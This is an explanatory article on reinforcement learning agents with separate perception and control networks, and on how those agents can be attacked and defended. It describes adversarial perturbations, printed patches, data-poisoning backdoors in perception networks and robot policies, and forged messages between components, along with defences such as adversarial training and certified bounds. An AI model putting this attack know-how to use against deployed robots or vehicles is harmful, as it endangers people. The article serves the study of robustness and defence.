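# Reinforcement learning agents with separate perception and control, and attacks on the perception network

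## How an agent is divided into a state estimator and a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the result was. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Engineers have trained robot hands, racing drones and simulated cars this way.

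An agent that works from camera images often has two parts. The state estimator is a neural network that turns each image into a short list of estimates, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The policy, usually also a neural network, uses that list to choose an action. Networks that process images can make serious errors when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. In a two-part agent, these errors give the policy false estimates to act on. The policy acts many times a second, and each mistake changes the situation in which it chooses its next action.

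### States, observations and rewards

The state s is the set of facts that matter for the task. In driving, that means mostly the positions and speeds of the vehicles. At each time step the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and a reward r arrives. The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

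The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Many algorithms also learn an action-value function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An agent with a good Q can pick the action with the highest value.

A robot with a camera receives an observation o, perhaps a few hundred thousand pixel values, rather than the state s. Some of the state may be missing from the observation. For example, a single frame shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving, and a lorry can hide a motorcycle completely. The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, which *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines by seven components: the possible states,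 actions and observations, the rule by which states change, the reward function, the probability of each observation, and the distribution of starting states. In principle the agent should base each action on everything it has observed so far, but in practice designers give it the last few frames or a network with some memory. The shorthand o covers those cases too.

### The composite policy

The state estimator g maps an observation o to an estimated state ŝ = g(o), and the policy π maps ŝ to an action, so the whole agent is the composition π(g(o)). The estimated state passed from g to π is the interface. An end-to-end policy is a single network that maps o to an action without requiring a state estimate.

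A two-part agent and an undivided agent both map images to actions. The two-part agent also produces an intermediate state estimate, whose meaning the designers fixed in advance and which they can compare with the true state.

Training g requires the true state s, which a simulator supplies. A program that renders an image of a road, for example, already has the position of every car. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) presents a partially supervised framework, which assumes that the true state is available during training but not when the agent acts. Such information is called privileged information. The framework trains g by supervised learning, minimising the squared error ‖g(o) − s‖², and trains the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

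### An early example: OpenAI's robot hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation, with a new orientation requested after each success until the hand dropped the block. OpenAI trained the policy first, entirely in simulation. The policy received 22 numbers as input: the positions of the five fingertips, the position of the block, and the rotation still needed. A second network, used only in training to predict future reward, also received information that the policy did not, such as the block's velocity.

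They then ran the finished policy in the simulator until they had a million states, rendered each as images from three cameras with random colours, lighting and camera positions, and trained a separate network to recover the block's position and orientation by minimising mean squared error. On the real robot this pose estimator took over from the motion-capture system that had been tracking the block. (Motion capture still tracked the fingertips.)

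The hand completed a median of 13 successful rotations in a row when motion capture tracked the block, and 11.5 when the pose estimator did. That is a small loss, considering that the estimator was off by about 5 degrees and 9 millimetres on real images, compared with about 3 degrees and 3 millimetres on rendered images like those it was trained on.

A policy trained on exact states gave a more telling result. Andrychowicz and colleagues normally added random noise to the policy's inputs during training. When they left out the noise and used the pose estimator, the median fell from 11.5 to 3.5. The ratio is only a rough estimate because each policy had just ten trials and the results varied widely (from 1 to 46 for the noise-trained policy with vision). Still, the drop is consistent with the obvious explanation that a policy trained only on correct states has not learned to handle wrong ones.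 Random noise gives it some training on wrong states, though an attacker's errors may not resemble random noise.

*DeXtreme* (2022) later used the same arrangement on a cheaper hand, with a vision-based policy competitive with policies that had motion-capture data.

### Training the parts in sequence or together

Training the policy before the estimator, as OpenAI did, lets the estimator train on the states that this particular policy visits, so it is accurate where it needs to be. Wu and colleagues follow the same order in their driving experiments, training g while the simulated car mostly follows the trained policy, with some random actions mixed in. They also note that it is usually best to fine-tune a ready-made perception network during reinforcement learning, for the same reason.

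When the estimator and the policy are trained in sequence, the two don't adapt to each other as they learn. In a system that preceded *Estimator-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Robust Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation* (2023), the same group combined a learned estimator and a policy only towards the end of training, and both then needed several rounds of refinement, with more than one reward function. The 2023 method trains the two at the same time. *Composing Dextrous Grasping and In-hand Manipulation via Scoring with a Reinforcement Learning Critic* (2025) uses this method for a hand that works by touch. A vision system supplies the object's starting pose, and the estimator then tracks the object using only the history of the hand's joint measurements.

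Designers can train the two networks together in two ways. They can train both at the same time, each on its own loss, so that g still learns only to estimate the true state. Or they can let the gradient of the policy's loss flow back through the interface into g, which then learns to output whatever helps the policy. Unless a supervised loss also trains g to match the true state, an output that used to represent the distance to the car ahead can gradually stop measuring it and become a code that only the two networks share.

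### What passes across the interface

At one end of the range of designs, the interface carries named physical quantities. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone of this kind, built at Delft University of Technology. The drone won the Abu Dhabi autonomous racing competition in April 2025 and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. A neural network marks which pixels of the camera image belong to a racing gate. Conventional geometric methods then find the gate's corners and calculate the drone's position from where they appear in the image. A Kalman filter (a standard method for combining uncertain measurements over time) merges the result with readings from motion sensors. The estimated state goes to a small policy network, three layers of 64 neurons, which sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Only the policy network was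 trained with reinforcement learning, and the gate-marking network is the only learned part of the estimator.

Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* describes a similar machine, Ace, a table-tennis robot that has beaten a professional player. Twelve high-speed sensors track the ball and its spin with a delay of about 10 milliseconds, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation controls the swing.

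An intermediate image is a looser interface between perception and control. One example is MonoRace's gate mask, an image of the scene that shows only what is gate and what is not. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025), another Delft project whose members had mostly worked on MonoRace too, skips the corners, the geometry and the Kalman filter. It feeds the mask, along with measured rotation rates and motor speeds, to a world-model agent. Such an agent encodes its observations into a learned list of numbers, usually called a latent state, and learns to predict how that state will change after each action. The policy can then practise on predicted sequences instead of simulated flights, which greatly reduces the amount of image rendering.

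Nobody decides in advance what each number in a latent state should mean. Verraest and colleagues make SkyDreamer's latent state partly interpretable by also training the model to decode it into privileged quantities: the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the angles of its camera, and physical properties of the airframe. The drone uses the decoded state to keep track of its progress around the course. But the policy acts on the whole latent state, so other parts of it could be wrong even when the decoded position is accurate. A separately trained network first turns the camera image into a mask, so SkyDreamer still has a perception stage that someone could attack on its own, even though its designers call the system end-to-end.

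In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) tested how much information an interface of this kind should carry. They trained driving systems by imitation learning, that is, by copying expert driving, without reward. The interface was a grid of learned features laid out like a map seen from above. With the full grid of 100 by 100 cells, the system completed 36% of its simulated test routes. Cropping the sides of the grid and merging the remaining cells into a 25 by 15 grid raised this to 57%, but at 20 by 12 it fell to 41%. They suspect that the planner, given the full grid, had learned to rely on irrelevant landmarks in the training data, and their examples of where it directed its attention support this. The average error on recorded driving was almost the same for the full grid and the best one (1.45 metres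 against 1.43), so testing only on recordings would have missed the effect, which appeared in closed-loop simulation, where each action affects the next observation.

End-to-end agents have no interface between the state estimator and the policy. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) traces this design to ALVINN, a 1989 network that mapped a 30-by-32-pixel road image and laser range readings directly to a steering direction. In drone racing, this design has been slow to work outside simulation. Verraest and colleagues compare four earlier vision-based racing policies described as end-to-end, and only one of them flew on images from a real camera. The other three flew real drones, but on images rendered from motion-capture positions.

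### Why designers divide the agent, and what they complain about

The most obvious reason to divide an agent this way is to reuse existing data. As Wu and colleagues point out, large labelled collections of road images already exist, and a designer can train g on them without reinforcement learning. There is no obvious way to use a label such as "cyclist, 12 metres ahead" to train an end-to-end policy.

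Faults are also easier to find, because comparing ŝ with s at the time of a crash shows whether the estimator or the policy failed. The policy with which Bahnam and colleagues later won the main time trial crashed in two of its first four flights. They traced both crashes to the accelerometer, which hit its 16 g limit in the tightest manoeuvres and caused errors in the position estimate. They changed the estimator to fall back on a model of the drone's motion whenever the sensor reached its limit, and the unchanged policy finished its next three flights. Seven flights is a tiny sample, but the diagnosis didn't depend on the number of flights, because the corrected estimator predicted the crash when run on the logs of the failed flights.

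The reason for the division most relevant to attacks is that people can define safety in terms of states. Wu and colleagues define an unsafe state, in simulated driving, as a collision or coming within one unit of distance of another vehicle. Nobody knows how to write the same rule over pixels. The rule concerns the true state, so in a simulator one can check it just as well for an end-to-end agent. But the division adds an intermediate quantity, ŝ, in the same units as the rule, so someone who wants a proof can first work out how wrong ŝ can be and then what the policy might do in response.

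Robotics researchers have complained about this kind of division for decades. Errors accumulate from one stage to the next. In Kapse's example, a perception module misreads a traffic light and the planner, working correctly, drives into the junction. Holtz and colleagues add that information is lost between modules and that the modules pursue conflicting objectives. For example, squared error penalises a one-metre mistake equally whether the car is 80 metres ahead or in the next lane, but only the mistake about the car in the next lane is likely to cause a crash.

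A hand-designed interface is also rigid. MonoRace depends on rectangular gates of known size. It also could not detect other drones, so when four drones raced at once it flew into one of the others, and a better policy could not have prevented this. Bahnam and colleagues list the separation of vision and control among the system's shortcomings. Their policy was trained as if state estimates were always correct, and the simulator did not model estimation errors accurately, so it predicted the real drone's crash rate poorly. They suggest end-to-end learning as a possible remedy.

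When no one is attacking the agent, it is hard to say whether dividing it works better than a looser design. Some of the best physical machines so far use the division, but SkyDreamer, which has a looser design, reached 21 metres per second and 6 g, which suggests that such designs are catching up.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to the input, chosen to make a network fail. The agent receives o + δ instead of o. To keep the problem meaningful, researchers require ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in some stated norm, where ε is the perturbation budget. The set of all inputs within distance ε of o is the ε-ball around o.

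The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 allows every pixel to move up or down by one level, which no one would see. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. In a greyscale image of 384 by 384 pixels, moving every pixel by one level gives an ℓ2 length of 384/255, or about 1.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget could instead turn two pixels from black to white.

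A simple calculation shows why changing each pixel by one level can be enough. Suppose an estimator computes a distance in metres as a weighted sum of those 147,456 pixels, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Random changes of one level up or down mostly cancel, typically shifting the estimate by about 1.5 centimetres. An attacker who knows the weights can change each pixel by one level in the direction that increases the sum, so the changes add up and shift the estimate by 5.8 metres. Real networks are not weighted sums, but for small changes to the input they often behave enough like them for the same attack to work.

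In a one-step gradient attack, the attacker picks a loss L that measures failure, computes its gradient with respect to the input, and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. The resulting perturbation is δ = ε · sign(∇L). A multi-step attack, of which the standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves δ back inside the ε-ball whenever it leaves. This takes more computation but usually finds more damaging perturbations, because the gradient changes along the way.

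Both need the gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the networks' parameters and can compute it exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, or build a substitute network and attack that, hoping the perturbation also works on the original. Researchers who test defences generally prefer white-box attacks, because a defence that relies on secret parameters may fail if they leak.

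Adversarial training is the most common defence. At each update the training algorithm looks for a damaging perturbation within the budget and adjusts the network to do well on the perturbed input, so that it minimises a worst-case loss instead of an average one:

minimise over θ: the average, over o, of max L(θ, o + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. Finding the true maximum is usually infeasible, so in practice the algorithm approximates it with a multi-step attack or trains against a calculated upper bound on the loss. Wu and colleagues trained their driving agents with small ℓ∞ perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255, which let each pixel change by at most one, two or three brightness levels.

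## What the division exposes to an attacker

A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an outsider can influence it. For an attacker who can only alter the camera image, a two-part agent has the same attack surface as an end-to-end policy. The agent has two networks and a connection between them, but π(g(o)) is still one function of one observation.

End-to-end policies are also easy to fool. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms to play four Atari games from screen images. A one-step gradient attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more in many cases. That budget is about a quarter of one level on the usual 256-level scale, so rounding the image to those levels would erase the perturbation. This attack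 therefore only suits someone who can change the pixel values after the camera has produced them.

They also tried limiting the total change summed over all pixels (the ℓ1 norm). In the game Pong, the best such perturbation added a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. Nobody had trained the policy to output the ball's position, but the attack in effect gave it a false one. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) point out in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* that any controller working from images has to extract the state from them, whether or not it has an explicit state estimate.

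Separating perception from control can change how much an attacker needs to know and where, besides the camera, they can interfere. It does not give them a new way to attack through the camera.

### Attacking the estimator without the policy

An attacker can corrupt the state estimate by searching for the perturbation δ that maximises ‖g(o + δ) − g(o)‖. This white-box attack requires only the parameters of the perception network g, not the policy, the reward function or a simulator of the task.

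Something close to this works on robot arms. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that take a camera image and a written instruction and output the movements of an arm. Using only encoder parameters, they designed a square patch, covering about 5% of the image, to distort what the visual encoder passes on. On OpenVLA, the most vulnerable of their three models, the patch raised the failure rate to 100% in all four sets of simulated tasks, from between 12% and 48% without it. Two earlier attacks that used the whole model's parameters did no better. (A patch of random noise also raised failures, to between 35% and 75%, so part of the damage came simply from having a distracting square in the picture.)

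OpenVLA is an end-to-end policy trained on demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, and its encoder outputs a long list of unnamed features. The exposure comes from a perception network that an attacker can obtain separately, so an end-to-end policy built on a public encoder is exposed too.

A wrong estimate also does not necessarily lead to a crash. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs with patterns that earlier researchers had designed to hide them from object detectors. They filmed the signs from a range of distances, measured how often each detector missed them, and reproduced those miss rates in a simulated car with a conventional tracker, planner and controller. By their measure, the best attack hid the sign 71% of the time, but the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles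 per hour.

The 71% figure overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over distances from 4 to 45 metres, and that detector could not detect an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, so by the same measure it would have missed about 66% without an attack. At closer range, the detectors still found the sign often enough for the tracker to pick it up before the car had to brake. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the braking distance and the rest of the driving system, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

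An attacker who knew only the detector could fool it, but needed some knowledge of the components that used its output to cause a traffic violation. The car had a hand-designed planner and a tracker that kept the sign in memory from frame to frame. A learned policy that acts directly on each new estimate would probably have less protection.

### Borrowed networks and poisoned data

The chance to reuse a ready-made perception network or labelled road images, one of the main attractions of dividing an agent, also helps attackers.

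If the perception network g is public, an attacker can download a copy, use it to compute a perturbation, and try that perturbation on the finished agent. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed for one policy also hurt other policies trained for the same game, even those trained with a different learning algorithm, though usually by less. Fine-tuning g during reinforcement learning moves it away from the public version, but relying on that as a defence would be unwise.

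An attacker can also target the perception network through its training data. In data poisoning, the attacker puts altered examples into a training set, often to create a backdoor, so that the trained network works normally until a chosen trigger, such as a particular object, comes into view. *6DAttack* (2025) describes backdoors in networks that estimate an object's position and orientation, as OpenAI's pose estimator does. When the trigger is in the picture, the estimate is off by an amount the attacker chose in advance. *BadDepth* (2025) considers a poisoned public dataset for networks that estimate distance from a single image. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network. A network trained on the dataset gives normal distances, except that a car carrying the trigger disappears from the depth map.

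Researchers have also tested such backdoors in the physical world, starting with *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), which includes trials on real vehicles. The backdoors are hard to find because, according to *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), they do not reduce accuracy on clean validation data.

Supervised learning makes it unusually easy for a poisoner to choose which error the perception network learns. Every training example pairs an image with a label, the correct value in metres or degrees, and the poisoner can replace that label with the wrong value they want. A policy trained end to end by reinforcement learning has no such labels to edit.

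Attackers can still poison the training data. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes an attack that inserts visual triggers into a small part of the training data for a mobile robot, whose policy maps camera images and other sensor readings directly to motion. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026), the policy acquires a backdoor from training data generated by a compromised world model. When robotics groups pool their demonstrations, a single malicious contributor can poison the shared dataset, a risk that *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) examines. The source of the data matters most. OpenAI rendered the training images for its robot hand itself, which would have given an attacker very little opportunity to poison them.

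Dividing a system into modules may even limit a backdoor's effect. In *Robot Collapse*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) attacked robots with separate planning, vision and motion modules. The robots used language models for planning and did not use reinforcement learning. The researchers observe that a backdoor in one module can fade before it affects the action, because other modules process that module's output. To avoid this, they posed as the supplier of a complete extra module. When this module detects the trigger, it changes the list of objects for the robot to find, and the remaining modules use the altered list as if it were genuine. On a physical arm, the three stronger versions of the attack produced the attacker's intended action in 35% to 56% of triggered trials, compared with 86% to 90% in simulation.

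### Tampering with the interface

In a large system, the estimator and the policy may be separate programs, with the estimator sending its state estimate to the policy as a message. Anyone who can send messages to the policy can bypass the camera and send a false ŝ directly. No perturbation budget limits this attack, and making g more robust doesn't prevent it.

Autoware, an open-source driving system, has this structure. *LLMSec-AV* (2026) describes it as a set of programs that exchange messages about perception, planning and control through ROS 2, a communication layer for robots. Any participant with network access can publish messages unless engineers set up optional security features. A receiving program also cannot distinguish unchanged data from a sender that has stopped working unless it checks timestamps or otherwise confirms that the sender is still running. The original ROS had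 no way to authenticate messages, according to *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024). For humanoid robots, *SoK* (2025) warns that replaying old motion readings would disrupt the robot's estimate of its own position and then its balance.

End-to-end agents have the same problem one step earlier, because camera images can also travel as messages. Khazraei and colleagues point out that compromising a sensor has the same effect on control as altering its measurements on the way to the controller. Altering video takes more work than altering an estimated state, though. An attacker can shift a car's apparent position by 10 metres in an estimated state by changing one number, but doing so in a video stream requires a convincing series of images.

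This exposure has the most familiar remedy of all, which is to authenticate messages. This is a standard computer security measure, and it protects images as well as state estimates. When g and π run inside a single program, they don't exchange messages that an attacker could forge.

### Errors the policy has never met

Results with OpenAI's robot hand suggest that a policy trained only on true states can do badly even with ordinary estimation errors. An attacker could cause larger errors and would choose them to do harm.

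The size of the errors also depends on where the agent is. Khazraei and colleagues model a perception network as accurate to within a fixed bound only near the operating point around which its designers collected training data. An attacker who pushes the agent out of that region may get further errors without additional effort.

An end-to-end policy does not have this gap, because its later layers learned from its earlier layers' output. The gap comes from the training schedule, so designers can narrow it by training π on ŝ instead of s, or by adding noise. But closing it adds little security, because experience of ordinary errors does not prepare a policy for worst-case ones. Every policy that Huang and colleagues attacked had trained end to end on its own features, and small perturbations still ruined its play.

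### How a narrow interface helps the defender

The numbers at the interface have a physical meaning, so a simple program can reject an estimate in which a car jumps 20 metres between two frames. A similar check for an end-to-end agent is more complex. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) trains a network for each of five Atari games, on a million frames per game, to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. It compares the policy's action probabilities on the real and predicted frames, and treats a large difference as a sign of attack. The paper assumes that the attacker does not know about the check. An attacker who knows about a check on the estimate ŝ can try to keep each false estimate plausible.

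A narrow interface also limits what an attacker can achieve through the camera. The attacker can alter several hundred thousand pixels, but the policy receives only a short list of numbers, and each stays within η of its true value if the perturbation budget cannot cause a larger error. Wu and colleagues build on this by bounding the estimates an attacker could produce, then finding which actions the policy might choose for any of them. For example, if a car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and every estimate the attacker could produce leads to braking or holding, the attacker cannot make it accelerate at that step. The limit offers little protection if η is large, and an error in a single number can cause a crash if that number is the distance to the car ahead.

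It is hard to say which design is easier to attack overall. *AD²* (2026) notes that most attack studies on driving have targeted modular systems and that researchers have only recently examined end-to-end ones, so modular systems may have more known attacks only because researchers have studied them for longer. On the arguments alone, the division adds the most exposure when a third party supplies g or when ŝ crosses an open network. It adds little when a team trains both networks on its own data and runs them in one program, provided the policy was also trained on the estimator's errors.

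### What the attacker is trying to achieve

Researchers describe attackers by their access and their aims. Access covers what an attacker can change, which may be objects in the scene, the image, the message carrying ŝ, the training data or a whole component. It also covers what the attacker knows, which ranges from the parameters of both networks to only the agent's outputs. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Wu and colleagues, lists five usual targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. For a two-part agent, it makes sense to add the interface between perception and control.

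An attacker's possible aims are easy to confuse, so an example helps to separate them. Suppose a car is travelling at 18 metres per second towards a stationary car. Its policy holds speed until the estimated gap falls below 30 metres, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 27 metres, so the car normally stops 3 metres short. Another car is in the next lane, 90 metres ahead. Suppose the attacker's budget is enough to shift the estimated distance of the far car by 30 metres, but the near car's by only 6 metres.

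| Aim | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The largest possible state error | Shifts the far car by 30 metres | The car brakes on time and stops 3 metres short |
| A chosen false state: an empty road | Fails, because a 6-metre shift cannot remove the near car | The car brakes on time and stops 3 metres short |
| A chosen action: hold speed for one more step of 0.1 seconds | Makes the near car look slightly farther away, once | The car brakes 1.8 metres late and stops 1.2 metres short |
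| Low predicted value | Makes the near car look 6 metres closer | The car brakes early and stops 9 metres short |
| An unsafe true state: a collision | Makes the near car look 6 metres farther away at every step | The car brakes at 24 metres and hits the other at 6 metres per second |

The last two attackers push the same number in opposite directions. Making the situation look as bad as possible causes the car to brake early, which is safe unless someone is following closely. The attacker who wants a collision must make the situation look better than it is for several steps. Wu and colleagues study this kind of attack, in which a sequence of perturbations, each within the budget, brings the true state into a forbidden set.

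Other researchers give the attacker different goals. Khazraei and colleagues study images that convey a chosen false state to drive the system somewhere unsafe. The attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) wants a robot to carry out a chosen action whenever a patch is in view, and *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) distinguishes this from choosing which object the robot should mishandle. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a common definition in which the attacker minimises the agent's total reward. An attack might do this without putting anyone in danger, for example by keeping a car in its parking space.

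World-model agents have no named state to falsify, so *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines five attack aims that target their outputs and latent state instead. The first three are to change the probabilities of the agent's actions, make its choice of action more random, and lower its predicted value. The fourth is to move the latent state as far as possible from what it would have been without the attack, which is the nearest equivalent of a large state error. Part of the latent state is memory, so the damage can outlast the frame that caused it. The fifth is to widen the gap between the latent state that the agent predicted and the one it infers from the new image.

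Lowering the predicted value is an odd goal for an attack on some agents. In the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, one network chooses the action and another predicts the value, mainly to guide training. Lowering the prediction changes these agents' behaviour only if the same perturbation also disturbs the latent state that both networks use. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value would not change its choice if an attack lowered every action's value equally.

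### What the ε-ball leaves out

The ε-ball threat model is convenient because a single number describes the attacker's strength, but it fits few physical attacks.

An ℓ∞ budget is generous in letting the attacker adjust every pixel of every frame as the agent moves. Lin and colleagues kept to video games because doing this at each time step in the physical world is difficult. The budget is also too strict to cover printed patches, which change a small part of the image by as much as the ink allows. A black square on a white wall, for example, exceeds any ℓ∞ budget below 1. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) instead limits the area of the patch and looks for a single design that works over time and from different viewpoints, since the attacker can't adjust a printed patch from frame to frame.

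Changes that grow over time don't fit the model either. Khazraei and colleagues argue that someone who controls a sensor has no reason to keep the changes small. Control theorists have long studied attacks that begin with tiny falsifications and gradually enlarge them, partly to avoid detection. An attacker could feed a lane-keeping car a series of images in which it appears to drift slowly to one side, so that the controller steers to the other. Each image follows plausibly from the one before, but the later ones are far outside any small ε-ball around the true images.

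A limit on an attack's size also doesn't account for its timing. In *STA* (2026), a second reinforcement learning agent learns to attack a driving policy that uses several sensors. At each step it decides whether to attack and which sensor to corrupt, within a finite budget for the whole drive. In the braking example, such an attacker would use its whole budget in the last few metres before the car has to brake.

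According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, the best defences based on diffusion models (a type of image generator) can blunt norm-bounded attacks, the standard threat model, even when ε is large. This is good evidence that they work against an attacker who adds faint noise to the image, but it doesn't show how they would handle a sticker on the back of a lorry.

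## How a wrong state estimate becomes a wrong action, and how errors grow

When an agent has separate perception and control, a sticker on a lorry and a layer of faint noise both affect the policy only by making the state estimate wrong. The immediate harm therefore depends on how far the estimate moves and how the policy responds. Over many steps, the harm also depends on how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

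### One decision

Take a policy with a continuous action, such as how hard to brake. If an attacker adds a small perturbation δ to the image, the estimated state changes by about J_g δ. Here J_g is the estimator's Jacobian, a table of how fast each estimated quantity changes with each pixel. The policy has a Jacobian too, J_π, which gives the change in action for a change in the estimated state. The chain rule of calculus combines them:

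change in action ≈ J_π J_g δ

When the estimate and the action are single numbers, the agent's sensitivity to pixels is simply the estimator's sensitivity times the policy's. Suppose the estimated gap to the car ahead moves by up to 300 metres per unit of pixel change, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and the policy brakes 0.5 metres per second squared harder for every metre the gap shrinks. The product is 150, so an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 can change the braking by up to 150/255, or about 0.59 metres per second squared. (A sensitivity of 300 metres is less extreme than it sounds, because a full unit of change would turn a black image white. The weighted-sum estimator with 147,456 pixels, used earlier as an illustration, has a sensitivity of about 1,475.)

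Halving either the perception network's sensitivity to its input or the policy's sensitivity to the estimated distance halves the effect of the attack. A policy that barely reacts to distance would protect the car from bad estimates, but it would drive poorly because it would also barely react to correct ones.

When the perception network estimates several quantities, multiplying the two networks' largest sensitivities gives only an upper limit on their combined sensitivity. For example, the estimator may be easiest to fool about a car 90 metres away, while the policy responds mostly to the car in front. The combined sensitivity is then lower than the product, because the estimation errors that are easiest to cause are not the ones that change the action most.

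Derivatives are also of little use for a policy that picks from a discrete set of actions. If the car either brakes or doesn't, a small change in the state estimate usually has no effect on the action, but it flips the action if it moves the estimate across a threshold.

### The error radius and the action margin

For such policies, the useful comparison is between two distances. The estimation error radius η is the largest error that the attacker's budget allows:

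η = max ‖g(o + δ) − s‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Suppose the estimate was already off by e₀ before the attack and moves by at most L per unit of pixel change. Then the worst-case estimation error η under a perturbation within the budget ε is at most e₀ + Lε. The action margin is the distance from the true state to the nearest state in which the policy would choose a different action. If η is smaller than this margin, no perturbation within the budget can change the action at that step.

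Suppose a car brakes whenever its estimated gap is below 20 metres. The true gap is 18 metres and the unattacked estimate is correct, which leaves a margin of 2 metres. As before, the estimate moves by at most 300 metres per unit of pixel change. A budget of 1/255 therefore shifts the estimate by at most 300/255 = 1.18 metres, to 19.18, and the car still brakes. A budget of 3/255 allows a shift of up to 3.53 metres, to 21.53, which could keep the car from braking. An attack needs a budget of at least 2/300, or about 1.7 brightness levels, to do this.

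The attacker is guaranteed to fail below the crossover, but succeeds above it only if some perturbation shifts the estimate by close to the calculated limit. For a deep network, that limit is often loose. Ordinary estimation errors also reduce the margin, so if the unattacked estimate had been 19 metres, a budget of 1/255 might have been enough for the attack to succeed.

An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value has the same kind of margin. Suppose the highest Q-value exceeds the second highest by Δ, and each Q-value changes by at most K per unit of change in the state. Moving the state estimate by a distance d lowers the highest Q-value by at most Kd and raises any other by at most Kd, so the agent's choice cannot change while d is below Δ/(2K).

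Margins change as the car moves. At a true gap of 10 metres the margin is 10 metres, and the attacker would need a budget of 8.5 brightness levels to prevent braking. But a car approaching an obstacle must cross the 20-metre threshold, where the margin is zero. With a budget of 3 levels (3/255), the attacker can delay braking until the true gap is 20 − 3.53 = 16.47 metres. Whether that causes a crash depends on the car's speed, which the margin at a single step does not include.

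### Why a low average error can mislead

Engineers usually judge an estimator by its average error on test images. Suppose a distance estimator is off by 0.1 metres on 99% of images and by 5 metres on the rest. Its average error is only about 0.15 metres, but a 5-metre error would easily prevent the braking in the example. Ordinary driving might rarely produce one of the bad images, but an attacker searches for them.

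Even if a policy chooses the wrong action for only a few state estimates, an attacker may be able to reach one of them from almost any starting point. For example, a policy might choose correctly on a 100-metre stretch of road except in strips one centimetre wide, one in the middle of every metre. It is wrong at 1% of positions, but an attacker who can shift the estimated position by up to half a metre in either direction can always move it into a bad strip.

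Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, proved that learned Q-functions can have this problem. They constructed a task in which a Q-function can have an arbitrarily small average error and choose badly in very few states, yet almost every state has one of those bad states within the attacker's reach. If the Q-function's largest error is also small, the attackable share of that task's states shrinks to roughly twice the attacker's reach, but standard training minimises an average error. The theorem shows that such a vulnerable Q-function exists, not that training produces one, but it is consistent with the observation that agents with excellent scores fail under tiny perturbations.

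### Errors in a closed loop

Now let the agent keep acting. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose that without steering this distance grows by 20% at each step. The controller estimates it as x + e, where e is the estimation error, and steers back by 0.7 times the estimate. The next distance is

x′ = 1.2x − 0.7(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.7e

With perfect estimates, the distance halves at each step. If |e| is never more than η, then |x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.7η. Applying this repeatedly gives a sum of past errors, each with half the weight of the one after it:

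|x| ≤ (shrinking effect of the start) + 0.7η(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

The series adds up to 2, so |x| settles within 1.4η. If an attacker makes the error −η at every step, a car starting from the centre drifts to 0.7η, then 1.05η, then 1.225η, approaching 1.4η. After a single error of −η, the car would move to 0.7η and then halve its distance from the centre at each step.

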